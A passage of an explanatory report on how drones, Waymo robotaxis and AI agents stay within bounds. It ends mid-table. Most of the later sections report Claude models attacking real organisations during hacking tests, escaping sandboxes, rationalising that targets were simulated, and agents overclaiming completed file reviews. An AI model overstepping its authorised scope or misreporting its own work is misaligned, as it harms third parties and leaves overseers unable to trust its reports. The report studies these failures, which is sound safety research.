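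Since then, enforcement has depended largely on catching pilots after a violation. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, reported that authorities across the United States were seizing drones and bringing charges, including against a man allegedly trying to film a church in Houston. These cases don't show that DJI's change increased such flights, because a crackdown produces more cases even if pilots behave as before. The US government's main dispute with DJI is over security. In August 2026, according to Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, the communications regulator proposed extending its restrictions to already approved models with equipment such as lidar or thermal cameras.

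In October, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* that DJI had warned about a pirated copy of its app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and turns off their remote identification. Safeguard would not stop a determined owner either, because in the prototype the operator loads the boundaries and could leave the device at home.

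## Waymo's robotaxis and flooded roads

A drone's owner can fly without a device like Safeguard, but the company that runs a robotaxi service, not the passenger, decides where its cars may go. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, can close a street or a whole city to its fleet on the same day. It needs this power because its cars have no driver to take over. Each car also assesses the road ahead. In 2026, floods and roadworks exposed weaknesses in both the company's closures and the cars' own assessments.

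### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places the event in San Antonio, and its later *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* adds that the water swept the car into a creek.

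To assess itself, a system must detect a condition and then judge whether that condition puts it outside its bounds, and either step can fail. Tesla's problem with impaired cameras is mainly detection, whereas the Waymo car in San Antonio detected the water but misjudged it.

The car probably had room to stop. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph and 8 metres from 20 mph, so slowing down made it easier to stop. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the failure to the lack of a rule requiring the car to stop for water. This may be right, but Waymo left the form's cause field blank.

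It is hard for a robotaxi to judge whether water is safe to cross because cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface, and most water on roads is harmless. If driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds about 0.1%. A car that cannot estimate the depth can rarely be that sure, so it will stop at puddles all over a wet city. Slowing down to gather more evidence is a sensible compromise, but the car still needs a rule for what to do if it reaches the water without enough evidence that it can cross.

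Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop them driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits made a car less likely to encounter water but did not improve its ability to assess it. On 24 April the company's safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had already applied the restrictions.

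NHTSA treated the restrictions as an interim remedy. In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development. It is unclear whether Waymo has since completed it.

### Late warnings in Atlanta

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio flood, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm had been rapid and unpredicted, and that the flooding began before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. One of the signals that could have triggered Waymo's limits was therefore missing. Waymo added that these alerts are "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring. That design is reasonable, but none of the other inputs led Waymo to close the street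 to its cars in time.

Waymo said that only one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were briefly held up. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, described a ride in which her car got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stayed there for five to ten minutes. Finally, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, and an agent had to reverse it again.

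Her account suggests two further weaknesses. A car that enters water at normal speed may not have detected it, which would be a different failure from the one in San Antonio, or it may have judged the water to be shallow. Pulling over, a standard fallback, is safe only if the car can recognise a safe place to stop.

Waymo's interim remedy did not change how the cars responded to water, and it was aimed at faster roads, so it may not have covered the street in Atlanta. The incident is therefore better evidence of the gaps in weather limits than of a failed software patch, which is how The Next Web reported it. Weather limits depend on somebody predicting or reporting a flood before a car reaches it, and they cannot cover floods that weather does not cause. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main.

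Suppose that a Waymo car passes a low point in a road every ten minutes, that a flood alert comes 30 minutes after the water becomes impassable, and that the company needs another ten minutes to redirect its cars. Four cars will reach the water before they can be redirected, and only their onboard systems can keep them out of it. If each has a 5% chance of driving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

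The cars' decisions are not independent, though, because they run the same software and encounter the same water, so they may all stop or all drive in. The company can reduce this risk by closing the road to the rest of the fleet as soon as the first car stops or gets stuck.

Waymo chose a much broader limit. By 21 May it had suspended service in five of the 11 cities where it offered paid rides: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and, since late April, San Antonio. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was the right response in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather".

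The suspension may have reduced passenger safety as well as Waymo's business. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The figure alone does not show whether that advantage holds in heavy rain, but if it does, a suspension moves some passengers into more dangerous cars. Knudsen finished her journey with a human Uber driver.

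### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars have also driven into roadworks, which are easier to anticipate than floods because most are planned. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

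On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In its report, Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. As with floods, the cars could go wrong in detecting the roadworks or in deciding how to respond to them.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving before it repaired the software. It imposed the limit on 19 May, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles on 8 June, began updating them on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one.

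The order makes sense because a company can close roads to its fleet within a day, while new software takes weeks to write and test. But the company must then decide when the repair is good enough to lift the restriction. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. At the 500,000 paid trips a week that The Next Web reported in May, eleven incidents would be about one per 260,000 trips, though many of those trips would not have used a freeway. The rate is low, but people may be working in any closed lane that a car enters.

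The following day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back freeway traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has effectively corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets and filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. As of late November, the company was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

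In June Waymo had set the restriction, written the new software and decided that it was ready, with a commercial reason to reopen the freeways soon. Because of the ban, Waymo must now convince the DMV in California that the repair works. NHTSA is examining another of Waymo's repairs, a software update meant to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

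### The cost of stopping at water

On 18 November heavy rain flooded San Francisco, and this time some Waymo cars stopped. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes one that halted in front of water spouting from manhole covers. Two lanes of the street were flooded, and the car blocked one of the few that other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city said he had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times at flooded streets.

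Stopping was probably better than driving into the water, as the San Antonio car had done. Human drivers misjudge floods too, and firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater that morning. A stopped car can still block the vehicles behind it, including ambulances. A good fallback for a robotaxi would be to turn round or wait somewhere out of the way, but that is hard in traffic when several nearby streets are under water.

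The passenger also could not reach Waymo's support staff, and guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, the storm weakened the human backup when the cars needed it most. Remote staff who can easily reverse one car out of a car park may be overwhelmed when a storm stops dozens of cars within an hour. Although the staff are far from the water, this is a common-cause failure.

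Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It suspended the service at around 11 a.m., after cars had become stuck. Before the next storm, the company agreed to stop its San Francisco service from 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides, St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Stopping service on every street, including those that would stay dry, avoided the problem of late data.

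### Clearance from road authorities and map services

More local information would allow narrower limits. A road authority could monitor conditions on each stretch of road, for example with a water gauge in an underpass or a record of where a construction crew has placed its cones. The authority, or a map service using its data, would then clear the stretch for driverless cars or withhold clearance. A car would enter only if the stretch was cleared and the car's own sensors detected no hazard.

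A gauge measures depth, which a car can't easily judge, while the car can detect water where nobody has installed a gauge. The two checks would therefore be less likely to miss the same flood, but their false alarms would add up. If the outside system wrongly closes 2% of safe roads and the car wrongly refuses 3%, the car will stay off almost 5% of the roads it could have used.

The system could also list only the roads that are closed and leave the rest open. If data stop arriving, a car with an old list of closures will drive into a newly flooded underpass, while a car that needs a fresh clearance will stop before it, much as a train slows to a halt when it receives no speed command. Requiring clearance is safer in a flood but makes the whole fleet depend on a data link. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outage of Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, left more than a hundred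 cars stationary in traffic in Wuhan. The report gives no cause, but the incident shows how much a simultaneous stop can disrupt traffic.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Waymo uses weather alerts and its own map restrictions, and since June it has also tried to identify planned freeway construction zones in advance. Road agencies in the United States can publish roadworks in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, and some flood-prone cities have water sensors at low crossings that switch on warning lights. But this information is advisory and can be out of date. If a crew closes a different lane than planned, the published data may be wrong until someone corrects it.

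Binding clearance for each stretch of road is still only a proposal. Public authorities currently intervene over much larger areas, as when California closed all its freeways to Waymo and San Francisco's mayor announced a citywide pause. Clearing each stretch separately would require many road agencies to install sensors and keep their data current, and someone would have to accept responsibility for a road wrongly marked as clear. Even a railway, which controls its own track, can wrongly mark a section as clear, as the collision at Fort Totten showed.

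Map services could cover more roads at lower cost by collecting reports from drivers and robotaxis, but a vehicle would still have to reach the water before the flood was reported. Clearance would be most useful for planned roadworks and low crossings that are known to flood, and least useful for a burst water main or a police officer who has just stopped traffic.

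## Claude models that misjudged whether they were in a closed test

In 2026, Anthropic was testing how well its Claude language models could break into computers. A sandbox was supposed to confine them to fictional targets, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The main remaining protection was the models' own judgement of whether the systems they reached were real, much as only a Waymo car's own judgement can keep it out of a flooded street that nobody has closed yet. In seven runs, the models attacked real organisations.

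A language model working as an agent alternates between writing out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and taking actions such as running a command, whose output it then reads. In these tests, each model could observe its surroundings only through text, so it had to work out from that text whether a website was real or a replica. The text included instructions in which Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

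### The four incidents

All the incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models. The instructions did not say which systems were in or out of bounds, so the sandbox was effectively the only bound.

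Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Its later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, re-examined the three incidents and added a fourth that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

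Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its fictional target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

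An internal research model, which Anthropic did not plan to release, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target elsewhere, it broke into another company's systems. It eventually recognised the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It then entered an outside party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

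The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The attacks might have remained unknown if Anthropic had not searched its own records.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had been misinformed about the internet, and in their reasoning they repeatedly described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

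By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the September assessment, it withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

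The same bias that leads a model to continue an attack can also lead it to write that the target is simulated. When this happens, the model's reasoning cannot serve as an independent check on its action. The July analysis, however, had treated the chain of thought as a reliable measure of what the model believed.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

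### How the researchers examined the runs

The simplest method was to read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. The researchers also cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question such as whether the target was real, and collected the model's answers. Both methods depend on the model giving an accurate and honest account of why it acted. Models do not always write down everything that influences them, and the answers changed with the wording of the question.

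In resampling, the researchers return to a point in the transcript, edit what the model has just read, and run the model from there many times to see whether its actions change. This tests the effect of a piece of evidence without relying on the model's explanation. However, the edits can look unnatural, and a model that resumes in the middle of an attack may continue partly because the attack is already in the transcript.

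Finally, the researchers used two interpretability tools to look for information in the numbers a network computes internally. One translates these numbers into a paragraph of ordinary language, which can include invented details. The other scores only single words, based on how closely the numbers resemble those that usually precede each word.

Anthropic places the most trust in the reasoning text and the answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That may be right for working out what a model meant. Resampling seems to be better evidence for the more practical question of what would have stopped the model, since it records what the model does. Language models graded most of the results of both kinds, and the researchers could not check every grade by hand, so they have more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

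### Mythos 5's reading of the evidence

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. The researchers showed each output from its run, without the surrounding context, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in 27%.

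The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the original was working on a task. But excluding the cases where the original took no position raises its figure only to about 1.5%. A bigger difference is that the copies had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access, so some of the gap could come from the original's ordinary trust in its instructions.

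The model came closest to the truth early on, when it noted in its reasoning that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then abandoned this view. According to the July report, it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the websites' identity, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged. The date was poor evidence of this, because a language model learns from text written before its release, so the true date may well be later than it expects.

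Its answers also changed as the run went on. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, around action 1,400, even though the evidence had not weakened. It jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier transcript for the second time. This suggests that the model's confidence came partly from its own accumulated text, but only tentatively, because the first condensing had no such effect.

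The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27%, compared with 13% of ordinary answers). Anthropic calls the effect small, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use such answers as a safety check.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it reversed itself and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It added that its next step was only to register an account, which was true, but the account was for publishing the package.

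Even 1% was too high because the possible harm far outweighs what is lost by stopping, as with the robotaxi approaching a flood. An agent that sincerely believes it is probably in a simulation can still be reckless to proceed.

### What changed its behaviour

In the resampling experiments, the researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, to the preceding output. The share of replays in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it noted that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and continued with "proceeding regardless".

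Only a blunt statement kept the model from ever uploading the package by the original route. The researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, and in 22% of replays with that line, the model searched for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model would avoid a target it knew to be real, but few agents that have left their sandbox will receive such a clear notice.

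In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The effect depended heavily on when the reminder came:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model. The model's own continued activity seems to weaken an instruction within a few turns, and the original run lasted almost 1,900 turns. The experiment began mid-attack, so it does not show how well a clear limit at the start would have held. Still, a written instruction to a language model evidently does not constrain it as consistently as NASA's Safeguard device constrains a drone, since the device applies the boundary as strictly at the end of a flight as at the beginning.

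The interpretability tools found hints of doubt that the model had not written down. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and 44 of these (19%) carried an internal signal that it was real. Signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were also slightly more common in sentences about the simulation than in comparable text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

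The translation tool also described 4% of the model's reassuring answers as rationalisations, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that the tool may simply have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. The company considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, and it is too weak to show that the model was lying.

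### The research model and the option to abandon the task

Unlike Mythos 5, the research model seriously tried to find out where it was. After its target vanished, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

Some evidence did suggest a simulation, since a well-known online storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. But separate copies of the model classified 66% of the individual observations as signs of the real internet. The original's reasoning classified only 31% that way, with 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Running tests did not help much when the model interpreting the results was also looking for a usable target.

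Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted the problem when asked. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real. These admissions did not reliably change its behaviour. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it then carried on, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

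The model's eventual decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was also unusual. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were an independent 5.5% for every ten actions, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

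Changing the instructions was far more effective. The researchers told the model that if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid justification. When they replayed the run from the point where the model discovered its target was gone, it took this option within four turns every time. When they replayed it from a later point, when the model was deliberating about the internet, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time.

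This suggests that part of the problem was a missing fallback. The research model had correctly detected that its target was gone, but it had no approved way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a stop command, but the command failed. A train that can detect the end of its authority also needs brakes, and an agent's exit deserves the same attention. The drop from 100% to 40% also suggests that an exit is most useful before the agent has committed to another plan.

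A model can use an easy exit to avoid difficult work. In 19% of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model had invented an excuse to give up. Requiring a justification may discourage this, but someone then has to check the justifications.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real in 89% of its answers. But in 75% of answers it said it was authorised to access the company's system, and in the other 25% it said it was unsure. It argued that the organisers must have included the company in the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

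When asked how likely each explanation was for the target it was attacking, the model on average assigned 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

The researchers next asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model then answered every time that its actions were not permitted. The questions were somewhat leading, so the 100% figure should be treated with caution. The more important finding is that the model could answer correctly from information it already had, but had not checked the source or scope of its authorisation until the researchers asked.

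The resampling results are stronger evidence because they concern the model's actions. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old only lowered this to 67%, so a designer who assumed the model had mistaken the company for a simulation would have done little by adding more signs that it was real. Adding a notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero.

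### How far the false instructions excuse the models

The people running the test had given the models a false statement at the start. Good cybersecurity exercises contain realistic details and often instruct participants to attack a target, so neither a convincing website nor such an instruction proved that the target was real. Nobody had told the models which systems to leave alone. These circumstances largely explain the models' first actions on the internet.

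A model that has been told it is in a simulation should become less sure of this as evidence to the contrary accumulates. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure that its instructions are correct, and each sign it encounters is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs multiply the odds that it is on the real internet by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes the two possibilities about equally likely. Ten signs make the odds about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Real evidence should change the model's belief more slowly, because the signs are not independent: a simulation good enough to fake one website would probably fake the next. That uncertainty is a reason for the model to look for a test that a simulation would fail, or to stop.

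Some of Mythos 5's own actions should also have made it suspicious. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, neither of which is likely to be part of a capture-the-flag exercise. The false instructions do not excuse Opus 4.7, which had concluded that the company was real and attacked it anyway.

In a separate case in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

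iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model considered it more likely that GitHub, the site hosting the code, was "genuinely real". It nevertheless appears to have treated the developers as part of the test. AISI itself is more cautious. Its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

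OpenAI's models have failed in much the same way as Claude, after a failure in the same contractor's test environment. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were also mistakenly connected to the internet in a test run by Irregular, and broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company.

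Training may help explain the bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that the website or application was not real. It was correct about that, but the same habit becomes dangerous when the model uses a real one. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, and the behaviour became less common as training progressed.

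Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, but released a version trained without them because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

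### Tests of newer models

Anthropic built simulations of the situations to see whether newer models would act the same way. In one, a hacking exercise had no solution within its stated scope, and the researchers counted runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In another, models had ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

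| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did clearly better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But in the hacking exercise they did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two older models that had themselves attacked real organisations. Only the escape test supports the hope expressed in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

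Neither set of figures predicts how often the models would do harm in real use. An automated auditor ran the tests and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear limits. It is also hard to test in simulation whether a model will mistake reality for a simulation. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, its reasoning included the correct claim that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5's reasoning usually included the same claim, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the infrastructure as real and the people as bots or actors.

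Replaying the original transcripts avoids part of this difficulty because they contain output from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its upload, it held back in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But at a similar point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. These tests covered only one turn and placed each model in the middle of another's work, so they provide little evidence of whether the model would have reached that point on its own.

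According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise that someone is evaluating them. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects a grade, or cause harm because it thinks nobody will be hurt. In both cases, its conduct in the test is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

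### METR's investigation

Almost all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, ran the tests and chose which transcripts to release. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the most serious case. By September it had also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR was to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic employees, who could share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

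As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. It has released two other assessments of Anthropic, but neither substitutes for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR had much better access for that work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic cited the risk of helping other AI developers, and METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

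## What AI agents report about their own compliance

Few people who use AI agents can commission an investigation like METR's. A developer who leaves an agent to work on a task for an hour usually learns what happened from the agent's final message. The agent therefore reports on its own conduct, including whether it stayed within its bounds.

### The plan, the action log and the self-report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records left by an executor, an agent that carries out a task or plan others have approved. The *plan* is what the agent said it would do. The *action log* lists what it did, such as files opened and commands run. The *self-report* is its final account of the work. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, while the harness that runs it logs each action as it happens.

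Suppose a company lets an agent edit files in only one folder. The agent may name that folder in its plan and confirm in its self-report that it stayed there, but it wrote both documents itself. If it opened a file elsewhere, only the log can be expected to show that. The log is therefore the natural check on the plan and the self-report, if it is complete.

### Overclaiming in file reviews

An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own records show it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens on long but entirely feasible tasks. They asked agents to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review a cloud infrastructure configuration,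 and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task's files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The researchers also told agents to state how they had scoped their reviews.

The researchers tested 12 models, with 20 runs per task. Eight were proprietary models running in their makers' command-line products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four were open-weight models running in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

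To check the reports, a script searched everything the agent's tools had returned for lines of text that occur in only one file. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it can delegate to). Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of touched and untouched files. It sorted the incomplete runs by whether the agent claimed a full review, didn't mention the gap, or admitted it.

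Agents left at least one required file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5%, its report did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The test was lenient, since reading one line of a file counted as touching it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. But the researchers made thorough reading tedious by design, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates probably overstate how often agents overclaim in everyday work.

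Requiring the agent to use subagents improved its work more than its reporting. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, this requirement raised the share of runs that touched every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in its report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A main agent that delegates has to rely partly on its subagents' self-reports, and Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass these on without verifying them.

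The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Most of the difference comes from unread text, since agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and less than 2% of the others. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it removes the reader's reason to look again. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), though anyone reading their reports would have known that the review was unfinished.

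### What a report with no admitted gap is worth

A manager who receives a report that mentions no gap wants to know how likely it is that the work is complete. Let *c* be the share of runs that are complete and *m* the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report. If every complete run also reports no gap, the answer is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*).

With the pooled completion rate of 32.1% and the lowest misleading rate, 59%, this gives 0.321 / (0.321 + 0.679 × 0.59), or 44%. With the highest rate, 96%, it gives 33%. A report with no admitted gap would therefore mean complete work only about 33% to 44% of the time. This range is illustrative, because it combines a completion rate for all the models with misleading rates for single ones. Each model's own run counts give a wider spread:

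| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report | No-gap reports that came from complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
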